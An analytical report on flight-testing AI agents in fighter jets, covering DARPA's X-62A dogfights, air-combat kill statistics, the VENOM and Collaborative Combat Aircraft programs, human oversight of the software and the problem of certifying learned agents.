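DARPA also pointed to the place of dogfighting in pilots' training. Pope and colleagues add that pilots must master it before they can move on to missions such as escorting other aircraft or attacking air defenses. This order makes sense for people, because students carry their judgment and feel for the jet from one lesson to the next. A network trained only to dogfight can't escort a bomber, because it has no input that describes the bomber. Most of what carries over to the next mission is the engineers' experience and any software they reuse.

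The strongest technical argument for dogfighting as a test is that a hard turn magnifies control errors. A jet turning at 11 degrees per second, as the X-62A would have at the speed and g reported from Kendall's flight, swings its nose 1.1 degrees in a tenth of a second. A command that late can leave the target outside a cone like the one used in the AlphaDogfight Trials. In an airliner's standard turn of three degrees per second, the same delay moves the nose only 0.3 degrees, too little to notice. A dogfight could therefore expose a timing fault that a test in gentle flight might miss.

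Finally, dogfights are dangerous. The accident data that The War Zone showed from DARPA's video help explain why pilots would take a safe dogfight seriously, but 21 flights are too few to show whether an agent is as safe as a human pilot. Suppose human pilots have one accident in 50,000 practice dogfight flights. An agent 100 times as dangerous would have one in 500, and would still have a 96 percent chance of completing 21 flights without an accident.

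### The Test Pilot School's reply

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, thinks people who focus on the dogfights miss the point. "Dogfighting was the problem to solve so we could start testing" autonomous AI in the air, he said, according to Kohler. Ryan Hefron answered questions about the score similarly. On this view, the fights were a way to work out how to put learned software into a jet, update it and fly it safely, so it matters little who won.

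This is a good defense of the dogfights as a test of safe flight. Air Force researchers had proposed formation flying for the hypothetical Have Leash test, and that would also have put a neural network in control near another jet. But a formation leader flies a planned path, while a dogfight opponent reacts to the agent and takes it into situations that nobody chose in advance. A dogfight is therefore a harder test of both the agent and the protections around it.

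Gray went on to say that every lesson applies to every task one could give an autonomous system, but only some lessons apply widely. These include how to load new software between flights and how a safety pilot takes over. Learning that an agent closes in too fast for a gun shot doesn't help engineers whose software has to decide which of 12 radar contacts is hostile.

If the dogfights were only a way to learn how to test, as the reply holds, they provide little evidence about whether the agents can beat human pilots.

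### How air-to-air kills happen

Critics of the test point out that fighters now rarely shoot each other down in dogfights. CSBA compiled 1,467 claimed kills of fixed-wing combat aircraft between 1965 and 2013. Of the 498 after the 1973 Yom Kippur War, 440 were made with missiles and 30 with guns. Only 59 came after 1990, two of them with guns. The more recent of those two was in 1992, when a Venezuelan F-16 shot down a propeller-driven trainer during a coup attempt. The last time one combat jet shot down another with a gun was in May 1988, when an Iranian F-4 hit an Iraqi Su-22.

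Pilots overclaim, and CSBA thinks the true number of losses is probably less than half the total. This has little effect on each weapon's share of the kills unless pilots overclaim more with one weapon than with another. In a blog post, Golan (2015) raised a more serious problem. The study sorts kills by missile type rather than by the distance of the shot, and a pilot can fire a long-range missile at an opponent in plain sight. He also objected that the study accepts claims from the Iran–Iraq War at face value.

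Older wars show how large the difference can be. In *Promise and Reality* (2005), Patrick Higby, then an Air Force lieutenant colonel, counted American and Israeli kills in the four Cold War conflicts that involved radar-guided missiles, as well as American kills in the 1991 Gulf War. He took five nautical miles as the limit of visual range for most of them.

| Conflict | All kills | Guns | Heat-seeking missiles | Radar-guided missiles | Kills from beyond visual range |
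|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1965–68 | 117 | 40 | 51 | 26 | 0 |
| Vietnam, 1971–73 | 73 | 11 | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | 261 | 85 | 171 | 5 | 1 |
| Bekaa Valley, 1982 | 77 | 8 | 54 | 12 | 1 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 41 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 5 to 16 |

In four Cold War conflicts, 69 of the 73 kills with radar-guided missiles happened within visual range. Crews fired only 61 shots from farther away, and four of them hit. The main obstacle to long-range shots was identification, because pilots feared hitting their own side and often had to see an aircraft before they could shoot at it.

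Between an eighth and a half of the Gulf War kills came from long range, depending on the count. The estimates vary this much because the official survey's wording was vague. It could mean that 16 kills came from long-range shots, or only that pilots fired such shots at some point in 16 fights. Higby could confirm five long-range kills. CSBA used detailed interviews with the pilots and put 16 of 33 kills of fixed-wing aircraft beyond visual range, a figure that Golan's objection doesn't affect.

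But a kill within visual range is not necessarily a dogfight. In the Gulf War, pilots had to maneuver significantly to reach a firing position in only four of the 13 fights at visual range (or perhaps five, which fits the percentages in the same table better). This was also true in earlier wars. According to an Air Force analysis of 112 engagements in Vietnam, 80 percent of the crews who were shot down had not known that an attack was coming. Gerhard Barkhorn, a German pilot with 302 kills in the Second World War, thought that 80 to 90 percent of his victims had been unsuspecting, and considered a turning fight risky for little reward.

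In ACE's fights, both pilots and agents knew where the opponent was and when the fight would begin, so neither side could surprise the other. Good fighter pilots try to avoid fights that start this way.

CSBA expects pilots to avoid close fights even more in the future, because two capable opponents who meet at close range may well kill each other. Helmet displays let a pilot fire a modern heat-seeking missile at any aircraft the pilot can see, even one behind. These missiles also make a gun fight a weaker test of close combat, because an attacker who has gotten behind an opponent can still be shot.

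### Evidence from recent wars

The largest recent air battle was fought far beyond visual range. On May 7, 2025, a Pakistani J-10C shot down at least one Indian Rafale with a Chinese PL-15 missile from about 200 kilometers away, according to a Reuters account summarized by The Aviationist (2025). Militarnyi's *Indian Rafale Shot Down by Chinese PL-15 Missile at 200 km Range* reports that a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, gives the same distance but relies on Pakistani officials for it. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports missile exchanges at up to 100 miles (160 kilometers) and says more than 100 aircraft took part without either side entering the other's airspace. The exact distance is therefore uncertain. The loss is less uncertain, because the International Institute for Strategic Studies noted that imagery had verified one downed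 Rafale, according to The Wire, an Indian news site.

Turning performance had little to do with the result. Reuters reporters Shah and Patel (2025) trace the loss mainly to an Indian intelligence failure about the missile's range. Experts told them that Pakistan's fighters could also leave their radars off and use data from a surveillance plane farther back. According to an account in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal at RUSI, said the side with the best situational awareness, or knowledge of who was where, won.

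Evidence from the war in Ukraine is less clear. In July 2026, a Ukrainian F-16 shot down a Russian fighter, probably a Su-35, for the first time, but Ukraine did not disclose the weapon. Herald Business' *Ukraine's F-16 shoots down Russian Su-35 in first air-to-air kill* cites a report that a MiG-29 lured the Russian jet by pretending to attack a ground target, after which two F-16s joined in. Some Russian channels instead credited a ground-launched Patriot missile. If the report is right, the kill depended on three pilots working together, whatever the range.

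Before a Ukrainian F-16 first downed a Russian fighter, Ukraine's F-16s had mostly shot down drones and cruise missiles, about 2,200 of them according to the air force spokesman in Military Times' *‘Incredible work’: Ukrainian F-16 downs Russian fighter jet for first time* (2026). These targets rarely fight back, so the pilot needs to find them and reach them in time, which a dogfight doesn't test.

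News reports can make dogfights seem more common than they are. *Russian-Made Iranian Jet YAK-130 Gets Shot Down* (Singh, 2026) calls an Israeli F-35's kill of an Iranian Yak-130 the war's first "real dogfight" but doesn't specify the weapon or the range.

Two arguments still favor some testing at close range. Most kills since 1990 have come in lopsided fights, in which the winner had better radar and missiles and usually more help from surveillance aircraft. Those kills are weaker evidence about a war between equals, where jamming, stealth or strict identification rules could bring the jets closer together. Hard maneuvering also matters in long-range combat, since a pilot may have to dodge a missile. Higby lists Iraqi pilots' failure to take evasive action among the reasons that radar-guided missiles did better in 1991. An agent that has learned to fly a jet near its limits could use that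 skill without ever meeting an opponent up close, as the agents in Have Remy did.

### Sensing and identification

Writing in 2025, before the sensor-driven intercepts of 2026, Search lists four things that the X-62A lacked as a test of air combat: real sensors, contested environments, opponents who don't cooperate, and missions other than air-to-air. The list describes the fights of 2023 and 2024 well, although some items matter more than others.

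ACE's agents are sent the opponent's state, as if the enemy reported his own position. Radar data is far messier. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse, and it can mistake the echo of one pulse for that of the next. At 10,000 pulses a second, a pulse can travel only 15 kilometers out and back before the next one leaves. The echo from a jet 40 kilometers away then arrives shortly after a later pulse and makes the jet appear to be 10 kilometers away. Radars resolve this by varying the pulse rate, but an agent may still have to deal with uncertain tracks. Warning receivers can also report threats that aren't there, and infrared cameras can lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky.

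GPS jamming would degrade even the data that ACE's agents used. Without GPS, a jet estimates its position from its own measured motion, and Search gives an error that grows by at least 0.8 nautical miles per hour. After half an hour, each jet's estimate could be off by 2,400 feet. If the errors point in opposite directions, an agent that relies on both estimates would misplace its opponent by 4,900 feet, more than the range of the AlphaDogfight gun.

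A small experiment in the same paper shows that a capable autopilot can fail when its information is wrong. A simulated F-16 had to fly to a safe point, without GPS, through an area with enemy missile sites. A path-planning program chose the route, and an ordinary autopilot flew it. When the aircraft had a correct map of the sites, it got through reliably. When the map was out of date, the sensors sometimes missed the change, and the same autopilot flew the aircraft into a missile zone. The simulation was simple and took less than a week to build, but its result is probably typical of missions in which the enemy moves.

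The one good answer to the sensing objection is that Pakistan's pilots could also fight using positions sent by another aircraft, so an agent that relies on outside data is not unrealistic in principle. But a surveillance plane's track arrives late, contains errors and doesn't come from the target. ACE could easily have made its test more valid by delaying the data and adding errors to it.

Identification is the harder problem. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, and an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. On the fourth day of the Gulf War's air campaign, the coalition flew almost 800 combat missions over Iraq and the Iraqi air force 25. If the equipment worked 95 percent of the time, 40 coalition aircraft would have failed to answer, and the chance that a silent aircraft was friendly would have been

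$$\frac{0.05 \times 800}{0.05 \times 800 + 25} \approx 0.62.$$

If a pilot was equally likely to come across any of the aircraft, one who fired at every silent aircraft would have hit friends more often than enemies. The coalition avoided this largely because the crews of its radar aircraft could watch Iraqi jets take off and declare them hostile. An agent in a one-against-one fight never has to tell friends from enemies.

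A long-range fight also rewards different skills. American pilots in the Gulf War detected enemy aircraft on their own radars at 42 nautical miles on average and fired at 10. At a closing speed of 1,200 knots, that leaves 96 seconds between detecting and firing. With that much time, the quick, precise control that won the AlphaDogfight Trials matters less, and judgment about uncertain information matters more.

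### Teamwork and weapons

According to CSBA, even a winning position in a turning fight is dangerous because aiming takes all of a pilot's attention. The longer the fight lasts, the more likely it is that an unseen second enemy attacks. If another enemy arrives every two minutes on average, the chance that one turns up within $t$ minutes is $1 - e^{-t/2}$, which is 22 percent for a 30-second fight and 78 percent for a three-minute one. In a one-against-one test, a win after three minutes counts as much as a win after 30 seconds, but in a battle it may be a mistake to start the longer fight.

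In a RAND study of simulated combat that CSBA cites, pilots who could share information by data link as well as voice radio more than doubled their kill ratio. ACE ran team fights in simulation in 2021, but a human and an AI pilot dogfighting together in the air was still a future milestone when Hefron spoke to reporters in April 2024, according to Breaking Defense.

Weapons raise a similar difficulty. If the simulated missile on the X-62A scored hits too easily, the agents may have learned to seek shots that would miss in war, as the Sparrow often did over Vietnam. In 2024, Gorton and colleagues still considered it a significant challenge to build adaptive agents that can operate weapons and sensors as well as maneuver.

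### How cooperative the opponent was

The F-16 pilots who fought the X-62A kept a safe distance, started from agreed positions and stopped when somebody called a halt. They cooperated on safety, but not necessarily on tactics. Kendall described a very good pilot in an even fight, which suggests that the opponent he saw was trying to win.

Human pilots also prepare for war under training rules, and CSBA credits realistic practice with much improved skills among American crews by 1991. Fights under such rules therefore have some validity for people. But pilots know that the rules are artificial and can drop them in a war. An agent that has learned to stay 1,000 feet from its opponent cannot recognize that the limit is artificial. Its developers would have to retrain it to fight without the limit, and the retrained version would not be the one that flew the tests.

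An enemy would also look for the agent's habits. Aircraft running the same frozen software share the same weaknesses, so a maneuver that beats one should beat the others. ACE's human opponents had little chance to find such a maneuver because the agents changed almost daily over a couple of weeks. The Air Force could look for one by freezing a version, having several pilots fight it repeatedly, and rewarding whoever finds a reliable way to win.

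### Testing at long range directly

Flight tests of learned agents don't have to start with dogfights. In December 2022, the Air Force Research Laboratory's agents flew one-on-one fights beyond visual range in the X-62A against simulated opponents. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an agent for beyond-visual-range combat on a Gripen E fighter. Saab reported that the agent maneuvered the jet and cued the pilot to fire, and that one flight was against a real Gripen D.

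The Gripen flights weaken the argument that an agent has to master close combat first, as a student pilot does. They were also closer to how fighters shoot each other down today. But a long-range fight between two aircraft leaves out teams and crowded airspace, and it tests sensing only if the agent has to rely on the jet's own sensors. The 2023 dogfights remain a harder test of safety around other aircraft, because jets in a long-range fight can stay miles apart.

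The table covers ACE's flights on the X-62A up to Kendall's ride in May 2024 and leaves out its work in simulation.

| Capability | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hard maneuvers under learned control | Tested | 21 flights by September 2023, with a safety pilot and automatic trips |
| Following training rules near a crewed jet | Tested | No reported violations, but an undisclosed number of flights |
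| Updating agents between flights | Tested | Almost daily changes |
| Winning a close fight | Partly tested | Scores withheld; Kendall saw "roughly an even fight" |
| Using a gun or short-range missile | Partly tested | Simulated weapons, without published details |
| Beating an opponent who ignores training rules | Untested | All crewed opponents followed them |
| Finding and tracking an opponent with onboard sensors | Untested | Agents received the opponent's state |
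| Telling friend from enemy | Untested | One opponent, known in advance |
| Coping with jamming or the loss of GPS | Untested | Not part of the reported flights |
| Fighting as a team | Untested | Still a future milestone in April 2024 |
| Fighting beyond visual range | Untested | Flown by the Air Force Research Laboratory's separate program |

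## Later tests on the X-62A, Project VENOM and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

ACE's agents flew against a crewed jet without breaking the training rules, but they received the opponent's exact position, fought alone and always had a safety pilot aboard. Later programs have started to remove these conditions. The Test Pilot School has connected an agent to a real sensor on the X-62A. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the Air Force and DARPA have converted ordinary F-16s so that agents can eventually fly several at once. The Air Force is also buying uncrewed jets, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which cannot carry a safety pilot.

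### HAVE HEAT

The X-62A flew its 2023 dogfights without a radar. The Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office that invests in test equipment, is funding the Mission Systems Upgrade, which will add one. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* that the upgrade will let the jet test how combat systems work together and how it cooperates with other agents in the air. According to the 412th Test Wing, the Air Force unit that the school belongs to, the next phase will bring the radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, along with more computing power and modern data links.

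In the meantime, the school used an infrared sensor, Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds other aircraft by their heat. In the HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026, the pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38, a two-seat supersonic trainer, and passed the data to an agent that steered the X-62A into attack position. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Connecting the agents to the jet and testing them on the ground took three months.

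A Lockheed Martin vice president said that the company's AI could "effectively and reliably" act on sensor data. Judging its reliability requires knowing how many intercepts the agents attempted and how the T-38 flew. If they attempted exactly 27 and all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. A trainer flying straight is also much easier to intercept than one whose pilot is trying to escape, and Lockheed Martin described the T-38 only as a live target. The Air Force and the company made the results public on August 4 (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

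### What live sensor data changes

In ACE's fights, an agent received the same information about its opponent however well it maneuvered. With a real sensor, an agent that turns too hard may lose track of its opponent because the opponent leaves the sensor's field of view.

Distance is a particular problem for infrared sensors. A radar measures it by timing echoes, which also reveals the radar to the enemy. An infrared sensor gives away nothing but measures only direction. Suppose the target's position relative to the jet is

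$$\mathbf r(t) = \mathbf r_0 + \mathbf v t,$$

where $\mathbf r_0$ is the starting position and $\mathbf v$ the relative velocity. A target twice as far away and moving twice as fast relative to the jet, at $2\mathbf r_0 + 2\mathbf v t$, appears in exactly the same direction at every moment. The sensor can't tell the two apart, however long it watches.

The jet can solve this by turning. If it accelerates by a known amount $\mathbf a$, the relative position becomes

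$$\mathbf r(t) = \mathbf r_0 + \mathbf v t - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf a t^2,$$

and doubling $\mathbf r_0$ and $\mathbf v$ no longer gives the same directions. A jet that accelerates sideways at 20 meters per second squared, in a turn of a little over two g, moves 250 meters off its old path in five seconds. This shifts the direction of a target ten kilometers away by about 1.4 degrees, and of one 20 kilometers away by 0.7 degrees. If the sensor's directions are off by 0.1 degrees, the distance estimate is off by about 7 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second. The estimate also assumes that the target flew straight in the meantime.

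A good intercept may include a turn that would bring no benefit in training with perfect data. Lockheed Martin didn't explain how its agent got the distance to the T-38. The pod's own software may have estimated it, or the agent may have received it from another aircraft or the ground.

The agent also has to handle gaps in the sensor data. If a target turns at three g during a three-second gap, it ends up about 125 meters from where a straight-line prediction puts it. At a range of ten kilometers, this is an error of 0.7 degrees. At one kilometer it is seven degrees, which could be enough for a camera with a narrow field of view to miss the target.

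HAVE HEAT tested only part of this. By Lockheed Martin's account, the pod tracked the targets and gave the agent targeting information, so the agent probably received a processed track rather than an image. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that human operators also locked onto the targets. The tests showed that an agent can fly on imperfect data from a real sensor, but not that it can search the sky and pick out a target.

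### HAVE HOLIDAYS

The school ran a second program on the X-62A in the same month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put an agent from a company outside the main contractors on the jet. The 412th Test Wing also lists enhanced safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, and an additional computer chip for processing sensor data.

The safety rules had the same purpose as the Guardrails software that Singletary and colleagues flew in 2024 with a human pilot at the controls. The announcement doesn't include whether HAVE HOLIDAYS used the same method, or whether the rules ever had to correct the outside company's agent. Any such corrections would be the most useful result, because an agent might approach a limit in ways a test pilot wouldn't think of.

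### Project VENOM

The X-62A is a single aircraft with unusual equipment. Search says its design is too expensive and slow to build to be a model for a thousand CCAs, and that ACE's progress took tens of millions of dollars, years of work and hundreds of experts. Project VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model, instead converts six ordinary F-16s, which pilots call Vipers.

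The first three jets reached Eglin in 2024, according to Brewer and King's *F-16s to Be Modified for Autonomous Testing*. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* (2025) reports that the last one landed on April 1, 2025, when three others were already in the workshop. In *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight*, Air & Space Forces Magazine expected testing to start that October. The flights began in June 2026, after months of ground tests.

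ACE's contractors designed the VENOM Autonomy Kit, the equipment that makes the conversion possible. According to DARPA, the kit connects to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot flips a switch to give an agent control and flips it back to fly by hand. The kit includes an auto-throttle, which lets the software set the engine's thrust. Guardrails could not do this on the X-62A.

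Major Trent McMullen, who worked on the project at Eglin, told the magazine that the software's commands must not exceed what the aircraft or the pilot can withstand. The pilot is there to stop the agent and could be injured or pass out during a violent maneuver.

The June flights checked that the modified jets worked properly and safely. In July an agent controlled one of them in the air while a pilot aboard monitored it, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). DARPA called this "human-on-the-loop" testing, meaning that a person watches and can intervene but doesn't approve each action. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force described the agent's maneuvers or said how many flights it controlled.

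VENOM pilots have fewer protections than the X-62A's crews. The X-62A carries a second person and has its own safety trips, while DVIDS describes a VENOM pilot flying alone. The VENOM jet's original flight control computer should still block commands that an F-16 can't safely carry out, because the kit didn't change the computer's software. But its limits are set for competent pilots and are wider than the X-62A's.

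The X-62A could imitate the same standard F-16 in every test, while a VENOM agent has to handle the small differences between individual jets. This makes VENOM a better test of whether an agent could move into a fleet.

### AI Reinforcements

DARPA's AI Reinforcements (AIR) program will use the VENOM jets to test agents that fight in teams and beyond visual range. James Valpiani managed AIR after commanding the Test Pilot School. His successor at AIR, Patrick Highland, had measured pilots' trust in AI on the Iowa flights. The deputy manager, Terry Wilson, ran the Air Force Research Laboratory's program that flew long-range fights in the X-62A in December 2022.

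According to Search, AIR's agents will have to handle partial observability, concept drift and uncertainty. Partial observability means an agent can't see everything that matters, such as an enemy whose radar is off. Concept drift means the world changes after training, such as when the enemy gets a new missile or new tactics. A dogfight between two known jets involves little partial observability or concept drift.

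DARPA also wants faster and more predictive models, because an agent learns only what its simulator contains. In a made-up example, a simulator assumes that a missile reaches 40 nautical miles, but the real one reaches 36. An agent trained in it might learn to fire at 38. If the jets close at 1,200 knots, or 20 nautical miles a minute, the agent fires six seconds too early and wastes the missile. According to the Reuters account, India made a similar mistake about the range of Pakistan's PL-15 missiles in May 2025.

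Team combat involves more choices than a one-on-one fight. If each of four jets can attack any of four enemies, there are $4^4 = 256$ ways to assign the targets, even before deciding when to fire. Training is also harder because the team wins or loses together. One jet may draw the enemy's attention so that another can shoot, and rewarding each jet only for its own kills would train the first jet's AI pilot to stop helping.

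VENOM simulations began in 2024 with one-against-one fights and had reached two against two by April 2025, within and beyond visual range, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. The flights announced in July 2026 involved one agent-controlled jet at a time, as far as DARPA described them, and the next step is to fly several together.

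### Who supplies the CCA's software

The Air Force chose General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury for Increment 1, the first batch of CCAs. The prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The production contracts, announced on June 17, 2026, are for at least 150 jets by the end of the decade. The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000.

It buys the mission software separately. This software decides where the jet should go and what it should do, while the jet's own autopilot keeps it flying. U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that can compete for the work over six years:

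| Company | Funded to finish software for Increment 1 | Earlier role in ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Yes | None listed |
| RTX Collins Aerospace | Yes | Trust research with SoarTech |
| Shield AI | Yes | Agents for the X-62A |
| General Atomics | No | None listed |
| Lockheed Martin | No | X-62A flight controls; scaling to larger battles |
| Northrop Grumman | No | None listed |

The three funded companies have six months to improve their software. The Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, Col. Timothy Helfrich said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if pilots find the software useful in combat.

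The software has to fit the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of government-owned standards for how mission software and aircraft exchange information, so that the Air Force can move a program from one jet to another or replace it. Particle News (2026) reports that the Air Force checked this by running Collins's software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44.

A program that connects to a new jet may still fly it badly. If an agent trained on a jet that pulls nine g then flies one that pulls five, it turns only a little over half as fast as it did in training at the same speed. The problem is smaller if the software sends broad instructions, such as a heading and a speed, and leaves the details to each jet's autopilot. ACE's agents worked the stick and throttle directly, so how much of their skill carries over depends on how much control the software has over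 the new jets.

Public accounts of the CCA flights also don't specify which parts of the software are learned and which follow written rules. Shield AI trained its dogfighting agents with reinforcement learning, but its CCA software may not make every decision the same way.

### Flights and missile shots

Both jets carried missiles before the end of 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes tests that built up in stages, as on the X-62A. The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so engineers could check its handling. They then tested whether it carried out an operator's commands correctly, with a simulated weapon release. In July it fired a real AIM-120, a radar-guided missile, at a target that existed only as data.

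Mark Shushnar of Anduril called the shot an "end-to-end" strike. The War Zone (TWZ) quotes him as saying that the company's Lattice software received a target track and that an operator then tasked the aircraft. The YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Firing at a digital target can test the missile's release and the flow of data, but not whether the missile would have hit a jet trying to evade it.

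The jets have also started flying with others:

- In September 2026, Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported flights alongside crewed jets but placed the real trials of teamwork in the future.
- Anduril said the same month that it had tested its YFQ-44A alongside an F-35, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*.
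- In an October test, an F-22 pilot sent a YFQ-44A broad instructions from the air. This is close to the job of mission commander that DARPA described in 2019.
- On October 26, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation. They practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

Shield AI didn't give the number or type of jets in the formation flight, and it published no results showing how well the tactics worked. Indian Defense News reported that both types of CCA were due to take part in a larger exercise, Emerald Flag, in December.

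### The crash of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was lost. General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot calculation of the jet's weight and center of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

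An autopilot needs both numbers to balance the jet. In steady flight the tail has to counter a turning force of about

$$M = W\,(x_{\text{lift}} - x_{\text{cg}}),$$

where $W$ is the weight, $x_{\text{lift}}$ the point where the wing's lift acts and $x_{\text{cg}}$ the center of gravity. For a five-ton jet with 20 centimeters between the two points, this is about 9,800 newton-meters. If the center of gravity is ten centimeters from where the autopilot assumes it is, the force is wrong by half. (These numbers are made up, and General Atomics hasn't published how the error brought the jet down.) Close to the ground, there is little time to correct it.

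The company paused the YFQ-42A's flights for about six weeks and resumed them in May with new software. Helfrich said the crash played no part in the decision to award production contracts to both companies a few weeks later. Ignoring the crash is reasonable if the fault was specific and the fix worked, but a few weeks of flying is little evidence that it did.

The cause of the crash was in the autopilot, not the mission software, so the crash isn't evidence about learned agents. It does show a limit of ACE's tests, in which agents took over only after a pilot had reached a safe altitude, whereas an uncrewed jet's software has to handle the whole flight.

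### Flying without a safety pilot

The three kinds of test aircraft give people very different ways to stop the software:

| | X-62A | VENOM F-16 | CCA prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aboard | Safety pilot and a second person | Pilot | Nobody |
| How a person takes over | Switch in the cockpit | Switch in the cockpit | Commands by data link |
| What the software works from | Opponent's state; an infrared track in HAVE HEAT | Jet's own sensors, according to the plan | Target tracks, in the July missile shot |
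| Where the tests stood in late 2026 | 27 intercepts of a T-38; radar still to come | Agent in control of one jet | Formation flights and missile shots at digital targets |

The Air Force emphasizes that a human operator keeps command of a CCA at all times. But a remote operator depends on the data link and can't look out of the cockpit or feel the jet start to roll. In a nose-to-nose pass at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, even a safety pilot has to act while the jets are a mile and a half apart. Each extra second a remote operator needs, because of link delays or a less complete view, adds 1,760 feet to that distance. Jets in formation close far more slowly, so remote supervision is much more realistic there.

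The X-62A's safety trips stabilize the jet and hand control to a person. On an uncrewed jet, other software has to do part of the safety pilot's job. An automatic monitor would have to hand control to an autopilot, which would then have to fly the jet away from danger and land it.

This makes the April crash relevant. If the mission software does something dangerous on one flight in 100, and the backup independently fails to catch it one time in 100, an accident happens on one flight in 10,000. But if both rely on the same autopilot, and the autopilot itself causes a crash on one flight in 1,000, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000, and better mission software would barely lower it.

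Engineers can accept more risk with a CCA because nobody is aboard. A crash would be expensive but wouldn't kill a crew. Defense Daily reports an Air Force estimate of $20 million for a CCA without its mission equipment. Engineers can also fly the jets over empty land, as the Air Force did with both missile shots, or give them a way to end a flight deliberately, which no crew would accept. These measures protect people on the ground, but the pilot of an F-22 flying alongside still relies on the CCA to keep its distance.

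### Who decides to fire

After the July test, the Air Force stated that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons," as quoted in The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). This is stricter than the position Frank Kendall took after his ride in the X-62A, when he said he would trust AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

The rule is easier to follow in long-range combat. American pilots in the Gulf War had about a minute and a half between detecting an enemy on radar and firing, so an operator who takes five seconds to approve a shot uses about 5 percent of that time. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a head-on pass through the firing zone lasted under two seconds.

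The rule also makes the data link essential, because a CCA can't shoot under the rule if an enemy jams the link. The Air Force would then have to choose between temporarily losing the use of its jets and letting an operator approve targets in advance, which would leave more of the decision to software. The Air Force's announcements don't cover this case.

### The certification gap

In 2024 Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a pathway for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems. Two years later, when he was running the DARPA program that had put an agent in a converted fleet jet, he still saw the trustworthiness of combat AI as an open question. DARPA and the Air Force did not mention a new pathway in their 2026 announcements about the X-62A, VENOM and the CCAs. The military may have approved one without publishing it, but there is no public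 evidence of one.

The programs have found ways to avoid certifying a learned agent. When a pilot aboard can switch the agent off, the safety case rests on the pilot, so permission to test the agent is not certification. The CCA program may not need to certify a learned agent either, if engineers can show that the jet's conventional software will refuse any dangerous command. The mission software would then not be flight-critical, because its failure couldn't cause the loss of the aircraft.

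Whether this works depends on which dangers the conventional software covers. The software can readily enforce limits on g, altitude and airspace, as Guardrails did on the X-62A. Keeping clear of other aircraft is harder, and Guardrails didn't do it. If an agent can steer a CCA into the jet next to it and nothing blocks the command, the agent is flight-critical, even if the contract classifies it otherwise.

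Flight hours alone can't settle the matter in a reasonable time. If crashes occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of flying $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the fleet has to fly

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

hours without a crash. For one crash in 100,000 hours, that is 300,000 hours. A fleet of 150 jets flying 200 hours a year each would need ten years.

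Shield AI expects the Air Force to fly a mission, update the mission software overnight and fly again the next day, UA.News reported. ACE could work at that speed because the X-62A's protections stayed fixed while the agents changed. The same division would suit the CCAs. Engineers would verify a small safety program once and rarely change it, while the Air Force could update the mission software as often as it liked. Because the CCAs have no one aboard, their safety program would also have to handle the safety tasks left to the pilot aboard the X-62A.
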